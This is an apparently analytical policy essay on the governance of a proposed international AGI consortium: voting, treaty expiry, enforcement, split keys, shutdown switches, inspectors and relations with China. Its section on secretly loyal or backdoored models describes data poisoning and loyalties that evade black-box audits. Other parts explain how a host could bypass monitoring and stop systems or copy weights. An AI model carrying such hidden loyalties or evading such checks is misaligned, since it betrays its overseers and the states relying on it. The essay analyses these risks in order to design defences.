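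The project itself would face few such caps. The draft requires the project's models to be unable to help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, but that term presumably doesn't cover a sponsor's army. Changing it to "any person or government" would close the loophole. The draft also provides for a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that tie each rise in capability to stronger safeguards, but leaves its content to a later supermajority vote. The sponsors could set the first few capability thresholds in an annex before they sign.

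Somebody will have to revise these lines as the technology changes. Baruch's Authority would have redrawn the line between dangerous and safe activities itself, because it would have known the most. An AI project would also know the most about its models, but it would have an interest in finding them safe. Its engineers should supply the evidence, and a panel that doesn't share in the profits should decide where to redraw the lines.

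### The expiry date

Forethought's treaty is explicitly interim. The sponsors must make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The 2045 deadline applies only if AGI has not arrived by 2040.

Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it better with more thought and help from advanced AI. This is a good reason not to make the first arrangement permanent. But five years is a long time for an arrangement to last if the project gains a decisive strategic advantage in the first year.

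Forethought's demanding definition of AGI could delay the start of the five-year period, because it presumably covers jobs such as plumbing and nursing. If the project had software that outperformed every scientist but its robots were still too expensive to replace plumbers, AGI wouldn't officially exist and the five years wouldn't have begun.

An expert committee would decide the date if necessary, but the draft doesn't specify who appoints it. If a simple majority does, the US would choose the people who decide when the time limit on its own majority begins. The treaty could start the time limit earlier, for example when AI does most of the project's own research, and have the founders appoint the committee jointly.

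The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the sponsors can't agree on a successor. They could choose among several defaults, and each gives somebody a reason to stall:

| If there is no agreement | What follows | Who may gain by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| The interim terms continue | The project carries on with the same votes | The US, which keeps its majority |
| The organisation dissolves | The training limits end, and the members have to divide the models | Whoever has the most chips and staff, probably the US |
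| The project may run its existing models but not train stronger ones | Customers keep their services, but progress stops | Outside rivals, who can catch up |
| A formula in the original treaty takes effect | The votes change automatically | Whichever members the formula favours |

Intelsat used the first default, and its interim terms lasted three years beyond the target date. For an AI project, the fourth is the best choice, because members can't keep their old votes by stalling. The third could serve as a backup if members dispute the formula, but only briefly, because the project's lead would shrink in the meantime.

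The Coal and Steel Community shows that a powerful body can expire on schedule. Its treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 with a 50-year term and ended on 23 July 2002. According to CVCE, its members had agreed in the early 1990s to move its work gradually into the European Community's main treaty, so they had about a decade to prepare and an existing successor. Sponsors of a joint AI project would have neither unless they began drafting a successor treaty soon after signing the first.

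### Sovereignty and the enforcement exception

The strength of a promise not to interfere in other countries depends on its exceptions. Under Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The same sentence exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace.

The Security Council decides what counts as a threat and, according to the Council of Europe, has broad freedom to choose its response. In 1992 the Security Council found that the suffering caused by Somalia's civil war was a threat to international peace, and authorised foreign troops to secure the delivery of aid. The decision may have been right, but it shows that an internal crisis can fall under the exception. The protection therefore lasts only until the Security Council decides otherwise, although any of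 its five permanent members can veto such a decision.

Forethought's draft contains a promise not to use AI to violate "any country's national sovereignty", or to persecute people on its own soil. The promise is listed among the benefits for non-members in good standing, so other non-members don't get it, even though the wording sounds universal. The board decides who is in good standing, so it can vote to withdraw the promise from a country, and the countries that lose it will be those the board most wants to coerce.

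The draft also leaves "sovereignty" undefined. Sending tanks across a border would clearly violate it, but a campaign of AI-written messages that changed the result of an election might not. A list of forbidden acts would protect outsiders better than the word "sovereignty" does.

### A forbidden training run

Suppose a country outside the project has 500,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It starts a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, three times the project's limit. The run passes the limit after 58 days and would finish after 174. Under the draft treaty, the case could go like this:

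1. The country never signed the treaty, so it has broken no promise. For a non-member, the limit is only a condition of good standing.
2. Even trying to exceed the limit breaches that condition. The board votes, by a two-thirds majority, that the country is no longer in good standing.
3. The country loses its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and its AI-related trade. It also loses the sovereignty promise.
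4. The run continues. The board then votes on enforcement, which again needs two-thirds, and the draft sets no limit on the means.

The US and the other eight founders would together have just enough votes for this. They might begin with a cyberattack on the data centre. If they already had a superintelligence, they might go on to disable the country's armed forces so that it couldn't try again.

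A lawyer for the country could object that the project can enforce its agreements only against the parties to them. The board could reply that its duties imply a wider power, especially if the final treaty included the aim of preventing destabilising uses. With no court to settle the dispute, the board's reading would prevail.

Even if the project voted for an airstrike, the UN Charter would still forbid the sponsors to use force against the country, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. But the sponsors might call the strike self-defence, and it is less clear how the ban applies to sabotage by software.

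This power becomes more dangerous when the board combines it with its others. The board could lower the training limit, declare that a country had broken the new limit, and choose any punishment. It would then be making and enforcing a general rule for all states, which is a world-government mandate, under a treaty whose stated purpose is only to build AI.

### Closing the gap

The sponsors could add an article along these lines:

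1. The organisation may respond to a breach of this treaty, or to training by a non-member, only by publishing its evidence, suspending benefits under this treaty, stopping its own sales, and referring the matter to the UN Security Council.
2. The organisation may not use or threaten force, sabotage, cyberattack or covert influence against any state, whatever that state's standing. Members may not use the organisation's models for these purposes.
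3. No aim, implied power or past practice adds to the responses in paragraph 1.
4. Only an amendment that every founding member has ratified can change this article.

Without the second sentence of paragraph 2, members could borrow the AI and do on their own what the project is not allowed to do. The US would probably resist this sentence more than any other, because its armed forces would want the best AI available. If the US refused to sign, the sponsors could allow members to use the models to defend their own territory and networks, though governments sometimes describe their attacks as defence.

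The larger problem is that a dangerous run might go ahead. Losing trade may not stop a government that expects to gain a superintelligence, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against itself. In the example, the country would finish the run on day 174, while diplomats were still arguing.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely such a run is. Suppose there is a 4% chance that an outsider starts a run that would end in irreparable disaster unless someone used coercion, and that the project would stop half of these runs. Leaving the clause open then lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. If it also raises the chance that the board ends up ruling the world by more than 2 points, and that outcome would be equally bad, the sponsors should close it. Someone who put the chance of such a run at 40% would expect coercion to lower the chance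 of disaster by 20 points, and might reasonably want to keep that option.

Even then, the project with the strongest AI shouldn't hold that power. Governments could sign a separate enforcement treaty, with its own votes and court, and let the treaty's governing body order the shutdown of a particular data centre. This would be slower and require a second negotiation, but it would prevent one board from controlling both the superintelligence and enforcement.

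An emergency exception inside the project's own treaty would be quicker. It might let the project disable one data centre for 30 days if a court found that the run threatened mass deaths and eight of the nine founders agreed. The country might have two months to appeal, as states did under the coal and steel treaty. If that period began when the country passed the limit, the court could rule on about day 118 of the run, eight weeks before it ended. But a country with four times as many chips would finish the run in 43 days. To be useful against the fastest developers, the exception would have to work within days, when the evidence would be weakest and the board would have the most control over what the judges saw.

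## Making the limits hold against the strongest sponsor

The most likely breach would come from the country that hosts the project's computers. Suppose the project finishes a superintelligence in a data centre in Texas. The US president declares an emergency, orders the American contractor to hand over control of the machines and bars foreign inspectors from the site. The treaty forbids this and the other founders object, but the US already has the system and no longer needs their votes.

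Forethought proposes split keys and shutdown switches to guard against this, and would spread the data centres over several countries. Of these measures, the draft treaty in its appendix mentions only the location of the data centres, so founders who signed it would have no right to a key or a switch. The treaty also requires models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", but a government with soldiers in the building could take them without a cyberattack.

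### Splitting the key

Under the proposal, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that only two-thirds of the founders together could decrypt them. A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in cryptography. Weights fill terabytes, so it would be simplest to encrypt them with one short key and split the key. Here is how to split a key among three people so that any two can recover it:

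1. The key is 7. The project picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x.
2. Each person gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16).
3. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses x = 0 at a height of 7.
4. One person alone has a single point. Lines through it can cross x = 0 at any height, so the key could be anything.

Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so even the size of a point gives no clue to the key. A higher threshold needs a curve with more unknown numbers. For a threshold of six, the curve has six, and each of the nine founders holds one point on it. Any six founders can recover the key together, but five learn nothing about it. Any four can block its recovery by refusing, since only five are left.

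The US can always block major decisions under the voting rule, but six of the other eight founders could open the weights without it. To open them itself, the US would need five partners, four of which could come from the Five Eyes alliance. The project could give the US a veto by splitting the key in two, with one half for the US and the other shared among the eight allies so that any five could recover it. But then the US could lock everyone else out.

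Split keys protect stored copies of the weights well. A thief would have to steal six shares, and the project could still decrypt the weights if three founders lost theirs. But split keys don't protect a model while it is running, because the chips need the decrypted weights. The contractor also has usable weights throughout the months of training, before there is a finished model to encrypt, and could keep a copy.

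The founders might never notice that someone had copied the weights, since the originals would still be in place. They could cap the data leaving each site and watch for unexplained traffic. At a cap of one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of weights over the network would take 23 days, but the cap wouldn't stop someone from carrying them out on a disk.

### What secure chips could add

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose keeping some control over AI chips in another country by putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a security processor that checks what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. A joint project could have its chips decrypt the weights only inside the enclosure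 and run only software that six founders had signed.

The signatures could also expire. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a chip that locks after three months unless it has received a new approved update. A government that seized the data centre could then run it only until the current permission expired. If research had sped up tenfold, three months would be far too long, so the founders would want permissions that last only days. But that would give any four of them frequent chances to demand concessions for their signatures. Aarne and Petrie's partial remedy is to let a majority extend the current permission, so five of the nine founders could keep the chips running.

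The US shouldn't get a veto over these renewals. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could secretly bypass the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. With a veto, the US could do this to shut down its allies' data centres while keeping its own running. They also expect major states to insist on a veto, so a clause denying the US one may be among the hardest to negotiate.

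Chipmakers already sell some of the necessary security features, mostly for commercial uses. Aarne and Petrie doubt that these would withstand a determined government, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security. The security must be very strong because one compromised device may be enough to extract a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but the chance would fall to 0.1% if only one had been.

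American companies also design most AI chips, so the allies would have to worry about hidden weaknesses in them. One solution is to put two security processors on each chip, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The founders could start developing this design before they agree on anything else. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that verification technology is less sensitive than the models themselves, which makes it easier for countries to work on together.

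### Who may press the switch

Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding members access to shutdown switches, but doesn't specify whether one can act alone. Suppose each of the nine has an independent 2% chance a year of trying to stop the project wrongly. In a real emergency, each has a 50% chance of noticing and acting within an hour. The number of founders needed then makes a large difference:

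| Founders needed | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real emergency within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 91% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 25% |

The middle column treats mistakes made in the same year as simultaneous, so it overstates the risk when two or more founders have to agree. But one false alarm could fool several governments at once. Either way, a threshold of six would be a poor choice, because the US would need to win over or intimidate only a few allies to keep the machines running.

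The threshold could depend on how long the stop lasts. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar rule for staff, under which anyone worried about an extreme and imminent risk could trigger a first halt, and longer halts would need increasingly senior approval. In a consortium, one founder might be able to pause the project for 24 hours, three to extend the pause and six to shut it down for good. At the error rates above, the project would lose about four hours a year on average to wrongful one-day pauses. Each founder would need a quota, perhaps one pause every three months, so that no founder could stall the project by pausing it every day.

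The pause should also end automatically. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a supermajority before training resumes, which makes sense if the staff have found a dangerous capability. But if restarting required votes from six of the nine founders, any four could make a one-day pause permanent.

A switch can stop machines, but it can't recover copies of the model that somebody has already made. A host could also cut the cable that carries the stop command, so the chips should run only while they receive a regular signal. The founders could take turns stopping a small, randomly chosen group of chips every month, so that they don't first discover a disabled switch during a seizure.

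Forethought accepts that the US may refuse to let other countries stop its data centres. Its fallback, which Lukas Finnveden suggested, is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy the ones it owns. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the US would own 78% of the chips, and would still have them if the other eight founders destroyed all of theirs.

### One company's 35-second stop

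OpenAI already has a fast switch for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) gives more detail:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and send the number of any suspicious job to Control Room.
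2. When that job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If it doesn't, the software blocks the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them for each request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and separate arrangements cover the models the company sells.

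This is good evidence that a company can stop its own models quickly when it wants to, though it comes from OpenAI itself. In a seizure, the people running the machines would be the ones the founders needed to stop. They could replace the software that checks permissions, or run a secret job that bypasses the check. A joint version would therefore need to build the check into hardware that the host couldn't easily alter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also lists sandboxing (isolating models from other systems) as a safeguard, but a host could undo that too.

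Governments also take longer than software to decide. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, the US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even an hour is too long to prevent copying, because two terabytes can be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. So the switches can limit how long a thief uses the project's computers, but they probably can't stop the thief from copying the weights.

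### Half the computers on American soil

Forethought would put half of the computing power in the US, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and partly to make the project more attractive to the US government. The draft treaty puts the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries". One ally could therefore host that entire half and seize it, just as the US could seize its own. If the eight allies divided it equally, each would host about 6% of the project's computing power, or an eighth of the American share.

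If the US seized its half of the project's computers, the allies would still have the other half, and probably running copies of the same model. This is the main benefit of spreading out the data centres. The US would have a head start over each ally but no monopoly, and only half the computers it had expected to use. But if the allies pooled their computers and carried on, two nearly level projects would be racing each other, and developers have the most reason to skip precautions when a race is close.

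The other founders could also stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so an embargo would eventually hurt, but slowly. If chips last four years and wear out at a steady rate, the US would lose only about 6% of its stock in the first three months. An embargo might persuade a government that expected years of gradual progress, but not one that expected a decisive advantage within months. The other founders could also withdraw their staff and close their markets to the seized system, but these measures would have much the same limitation. Expiring chip permissions would be the fastest response if they worked.

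A more radical solution is to run some layers of the network in the US and the rest in Germany, so that neither country hosts a complete model and soldiers who seized either site would find only part of the weights. Signals take roughly a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return, so one conversation would produce only about ten word fragments a second. The project could compensate by running many conversations at once, but training a model this way would be much harder. Research agents that have to think for a long time would also become slow, and the project might lose its lead over outsiders. The founders could still use this arrangement for the few models they considered most dangerous.

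Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national project prepare responses to the theft of its weights and to internal power grabs. A consortium's founders could agree in advance which supplies would stop, and when, if a host took over a site. The host would know the consequences beforehand, and the allies wouldn't have to negotiate with each other during the crisis.

### Inspectors and staff from several countries

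Inspectors on site can raise the alarm even if they can't stop an army. For the factories that would make secure chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping one person from each major bloc present at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so giving each of the nine founders a post would require about 45 inspectors at every data centre. Two posts, both filled by countries other than the host, would need only about ten inspectors and might be enough to notice a seizure.

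The inspectors need a way to communicate that the host doesn't control. They could send a coded message every few hours to confirm that all is well, and a missed message would trigger the short pause. The host then couldn't silence them without causing a pause, but it could force them to send the code. A second code that looked normal but meant "under duress" would help guard against this.

Inspectors also need access to data centres, information and staff, because a guard at the door can't tell a permitted training run from a secret one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board of a national project to have the same access as the contractors on site, and the sponsors' own engineers at the contractor's site would need it too. The contractor could also require two people of different nationalities to approve any change to the security software or any movement of the weights. An American official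 would then have to recruit or coerce a foreigner to do either. This would make a quiet theft harder but would do little to stop an open seizure.

Some of the best warnings would probably come from American employees whom their own government had told to keep quiet. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel in which someone else represents the person raising a concern, who can then stay anonymous. In a joint project, an employee who told a foreign inspector about a secret order might be breaking American secrecy laws. The treaty would therefore have to require members to protect such disclosures in their own laws before work began.

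### A model that secretly favours one sponsor

The strongest sponsor might not need to seize anything if the AI already worked for it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes several ways to corrupt a model. A model with a systematic political bias slants its answers generally, which ordinary tests can detect fairly easily. A model with a backdoor behaves badly only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty schemes for its master in all sorts of situations, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency for this but may acquire them soon.

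The contractor has the best opportunity to plant a loyalty, because it chooses the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of different sizes. If auditors read one document in every thousand, they would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, and might not recognise it. The models in the experiment were small by current standards, and a flexible loyalty would probably be harder to instil than a simple backdoor. Still, the result suggests that auditors won't catch a careful saboteur by sampling the data.

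Auditors can look for a loyalty in four places:

- **The computers.** Access controls and logs that nobody can alter would show who changed the model or its training.
- **The data.** Records of where each document came from would help auditors trace suspicious material.
- **The model.** Auditors can test its behaviour from outside, or look for suspicious patterns in the weights.
- **The model in use.** Monitors can block harmful actions even if nobody has proved that the model is disloyal.

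Banerjee and Aarne consider all four approaches seriously underdeveloped. Tests that only query the model are the easiest for sponsors to share, since nobody has to reveal the weights. Auditors could give the model a thousand disputes between sponsors, swap the countries' names and see whether its advice changed. But a backdoor can stay dormant during such a test, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that a narrow loyalty could go undetected by auditors who couldn't look inside the model.

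The sponsors' engineers also need to examine the weights and training records. They shouldn't rely on the project's AI for this, because a disloyal model could hide its own disloyalty or its successor's. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who audit a project from those who estimate its risks. A consortium could add a team to check the AI's loyalty, with most of its members from outside the host country, and let it use another developer's AI systems.

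The sponsors could measure how well this team performs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. One group could plant loyalties in ten copies of a model and see how many the auditors found. Suppose they found six and never flagged a clean model. If the allies had put the chance of a hidden American loyalty at 20%, a clean audit would lower it to 9%. That is a useful reduction, but perhaps not enough for an AI that will design all its successors. A loyalty the auditors missed might affect the AI's behavior only when the sponsors' interests clashed, by which time the AI might be running their armed forces.

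### More sponsors, more leaks

Any of these inspectors and auditors could be a spy. Forethought lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of an international project, and some critics would reject such a project for this reason alone. If each of nine sponsors had a complete copy of the weights and an independent 3% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak would be 24% a year.

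But each sponsor can hold a share of a split key instead of a complete copy of the weights. Suppose spies had a 10% chance each year of stealing each founder's share. If these thefts were independent, the chance of getting six shares in a year would be about one in 16,000, compared with 10% if a single founder held the whole key. With split keys, adding sponsors can make the stored weights safer. Splitting the key doesn't protect running copies, so the project should run its best models at a few well-defended sites instead of giving every member a copy.

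Governments also bring skills that companies lack. According to a RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. The members' intelligence agencies could vet staff and warn the project about planned attacks. Countries with a real say in a joint project would have less reason to steal from it, although they might still spy on each other.

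Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can remember a method and take it home, and secret sharing can't prevent that. The project could limit how many people know the whole recipe, but the loyalty auditors need to understand much of it. Sponsors therefore have to accept some risk of leaks to get some protection against a takeover. A leaked method may help outsiders catch up by several months, which makes the race more dangerous. But the other founders can't tell whom the system obeys if nobody outside the host country understands it. A small international audit team is probably worth the risk for the allies, though an American government confident of its own intentions might disagree.

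## Dealing with outsiders and getting the needed parties to sign

Most governments will be outside the project, at least at first. An outsider that fears the result can race to build its own superintelligence, steal the weights or attack the data centres. The consortium has to offer such a state a better option than these. It also has to persuade the US to join, since no plan of this kind works without the US.

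### The good-standing offer

Forethought's draft sets two conditions for a non-member country to be in good standing. The country must verifiably not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission, and it must not have launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it can trade in AI products, buy access to the models the project opens to customers, and receive a fraction of the profits. Members also promise to respect its sovereignty, with the gaps described earlier, and to give it a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". The draft doesn't define that phrase, which might cover minerals in space, for example.

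Both conditions need tighter wording. The training condition concerns countries that have "themselves" tried to exceed the limit, but in China, as in the US, companies do the training. If Moonshot exceeded the limit, Beijing could say that the state had trained nothing. The condition on aggression is too broad. Most large states break into each other's networks, and the draft gives no date from which attacks count, so a strict board could disqualify China and Russia on the first day.

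Neither condition forbids a country from running a stolen model, because running a model isn't training one, and a bribed employee can carry the weights out without a cyberattack. The sponsors could fix these problems by making each country responsible for every developer on its territory, counting attacks only from the date of signing, and banning the use of stolen weights.

The word "verifiably" also implies inspectors, but the draft doesn't specify who would send them. A country that feared the project would be reluctant to show the project's staff where its data centres are and how they are defended. It would more readily accept inspectors from other non-members in good standing.

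### A limit that developers have probably passed

Developers seldom disclose how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it. The research group Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, half the limit of 10^27. If the largest runs kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, they passed the limit around the start of 2026 and are now near 4 × 10^27. This extrapolation is plausible because 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the limit in three months.

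For nearly every outsider, then, the limit forbids something it couldn't have done anyway. China is the main exception, and it would have to make a real sacrifice. The scheme would pay well over a hundred other countries for giving up nothing, but the payments may still be worth making because they give small states a reason not to host someone else's secret data centre.

The limit would also restrain China less each year. If training methods improve threefold annually, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a country that stayed under 10^27 could match a present-day run of 4 × 10^27 in about 15 months. The project could lower the limit, but the draft would still leave two ways around it:

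- It doesn't specify whether the computation already spent on a published model counts. If it doesn't, a country could start from the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and spend another 10^27 operations on improving them.
- It doesn't restrict how many copies of a model a country runs. A country could put a hundred thousand copies to work on AI research and remain in good standing.

### What a share would be worth

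Countries in good standing would divide the reserved 10% of the equity, half of it equally and half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, each equal share would be about 0.026%. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid all of it out:

| Country | Equal share | Share by population | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu (about 10,000 people) | $259 million | Under $0.1 million | About $26,000 |
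| Kenya (about 57 million) | $259 million | $350 million | About $11 |
| China (about 1.4 billion) | $259 million | $8.6 billion | About $6 |

Tuvalu would sign at once. China would get about $9 billion a year, less than 0.05% of its national output.

That is very little to offset a fear of domination. Suppose China's leaders thought giving up frontier development raised the chance of losing the country's independence by one percentage point. Even if they valued independence at only one year's output, about $19 trillion, the expected loss would be $190 billion, more than 20 years of payments. Access to AI-related trade might be worth far more than the equity, but a state that loses its independence can lose its trade and dividends too, so offering more doesn't remove the fear.

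A frightened state would get more reassurance from things it could check or keep. The project could let the state's auditors test whether the AI refuses orders to attack their country, using queries that reveal nothing about the weights. It could deliver some benefits early, such as vaccine factories and power stations that nobody can switch off from abroad. It could also let outsiders run somewhat older models on their own chips, so that they could defend their networks without asking permission. These measures would be believable because the project would give up some of its lead and leverage by taking them.

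### What the US would gain

Even if the other sponsors bought all the shares on offer, the US would pay 58% of the costs for 52% of the profits, because countries in good standing get their shares free. It would get more for each dollar by building alone. Sharing costs therefore helps the US only if it can't or won't fund the whole project itself.

**Talent.** Foreign researchers may grow uneasy about helping one country dominate their own. Forethought also thinks that some of the best American researchers would rather work for an international project than a national one, and would accept stricter security there. This seems right for some researchers, though high pay has so far kept most foreign ones in American laboratories.

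Members could promise the US priority access to chips and help ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expand. But the draft undermines this offer by leaving Taiwan out of the eight founding countries, so the founders can't promise the output of Taiwan's factories.

Outside checks would also protect Americans from each other, which may appeal to politicians more than Forethought's brief mention of it suggests. Each party must expect to lose the White House at some point, so politicians who wouldn't trust a president from the other party with sole command of a superintelligence might accept an allied veto. But the veto would also limit the sitting president, who would have to agree to it.

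### What the others could threaten

The other countries could also pressure the US. Forethought lists threats to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, close markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on American projects, build a rival system and, at the extreme, attack.

Equipment is the strongest of these. An embargo would barely shrink the existing stock of chips in its first few months, but it would stop the stock from growing. If the number of AI chips doubles every year, half of those in use a year from now haven't been made yet. The threat would work best before AGI arrives, while the US is still adding chips. The US could retaliate, though. ASML's most advanced machines depend on light sources that it builds in California, and all the supplier countries rely on American defence guarantees. Selling the machines to China instead would harm the allies' own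 security, so Washington might not believe the threat.

Closing markets would take more countries than the draft includes. The European Union sets trade policy for its members, so Germany and the Netherlands couldn't shut American AI out of Europe by themselves. A coalition that wanted to threaten this would need the EU's support.

A rival project is too far behind to be a credible threat. Forethought calls such a project an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker, but Airbus took decades to catch up with Boeing. It might work better, and cost less, for the allies to buy as many chips as they can and promise to use them only in a joint project. They would then have something to offer in negotiations even if they never trained a frontier model.

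Forethought argues that the threats needn't be very credible because the coalition would ask for so little, leaving the US in control of most decisions. This is a good argument for the draft's voting shares, but a weaker one for the clauses that would protect the allies in a crisis, such as foreign access to shutdown switches, because those are large demands. A coalition should save its strongest threats for securing those clauses. It also needs to agree on its terms before it approaches Washington, or the US can bargain with each country separately.

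### When leaders expect an intelligence explosion

The reasons to join depend on what American leaders believe about AI. In one case Forethought describes, they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or flight. They would then judge a consortium as they would any large industrial programme. Sharing costs would matter a lot, and few allies would risk a trade war over the terms.

In the other case, they think training methods might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, or the economy might start to double annually. Money then matters much less, and allies who feared total disempowerment might carry out threats that look absurd today. Forethought thinks these conditions are less likely, but that they would make an international project more likely.

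Leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would have more to fear from allies and rivals, but they would also give up more by sharing control. Whether they would sign depends on which effect is larger, and Forethought doesn't show that the fear would outweigh the loss of control.

If fear of an intelligence explosion would make American leaders more willing to join a consortium, designers should prepare mainly for the case where leaders are afraid. Suppose there is a 20% chance that American leaders come to expect an explosion, and a 20% chance that they would then join. If they don't expect one, the chance that they join is only 2%. On these numbers, if a consortium formed, there would be about a 71% chance that it formed when leaders expected an explosion. Its founders would then be negotiating in haste, and would probably sign whatever draft was ready.

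### The hard case: China

There are solid reasons to leave China out. Its intelligence services would gain staff and auditors inside the project, its government is authoritarian, and its presence might stop the US from joining at all.

One reason to include China is that Beijing could see exclusion as a threat. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, an American project would force China to choose between permanent subordination and military action. A consortium of nine American-aligned countries would look no safer to Beijing than a national project, and perhaps worse, since China would have fewer neutral countries to turn to. Rendall and colleagues add that both sides might enter a war expecting to win, because AI is much harder to count than missiles. Exclusion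 is meant to help the consortium win a race, but it could start that race if they are right that China isn't yet bent on racing.

The draft would let China join only as an ordinary member. China could buy votes, but it would hold no part of the key, have no shutdown switch and not be one of the founders whose consent is required for major decisions. With 15% of the equity, it would pay about $167 billion towards a $1 trillion training run whose results the US could use against it.

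Membership would also bring the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as H100s or better. This would add little for China, which can already buy the stronger H200 under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there have been few orders because China is trying to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. If he is right, a better chip might still tempt Beijing, but the sponsors would have to offer one well above an H100.

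A separate deal between the consortium and China looks more promising. It wouldn't give China access to the weights or the staff, and it could limit both sides. The conditions for good standing bind only outsiders, while the joint project may train models of any size, and China has no reason to accept a limit meant to put its rival further ahead. A deal might require each side to announce training runs above an agreed size, wait the same time before using a new model for AI research, and admit the other's inspectors to its largest data centres. The consortium would have to give up some of the monopoly that Forethought wants, but China would have less reason to steal from it or attack it.

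Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes something similar for the US and China, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Resilience has the advantage of not requiring either side to trust the other. Regardless of a treaty's terms, a country has less to fear from a rival's lead if its power grid can survive a cyberattack.

#### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

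The US and Chinese governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks in May. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think talks would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Gaining that information would be a reason to talk even for people who expect no treaty.

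In September Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing called them an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American name doesn't indicate that the talks are about superintelligence in particular, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to the White House, Xi agreed to the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

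On 10 November, Bessent said the US expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, they disagreed more broadly about how to govern AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control.

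They did agree, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This restrains how the two armies use AI, but not how fast anyone develops it. Both governments could keep the agreement even if a superintelligence planned an entire campaign and a general only approved it. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

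#### China's own organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it at that autumn's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. As China described it in 2025, the organisation would coordinate rules and technical standards and help developing countries get access to AI. It wouldn't build anything itself or limit what its members build.

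A rival body that offers open models and a seat now could compete with the consortium for outsiders. Kenya, for example, might reasonably prefer that to $11 a person if an American-led project succeeds. The consortium's sponsors could respond by raising the benefits of good standing or by letting countries belong to both. Allowing dual membership would be wiser if the sponsors hope for a deal with China later.

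### Threatening to disable each other's projects

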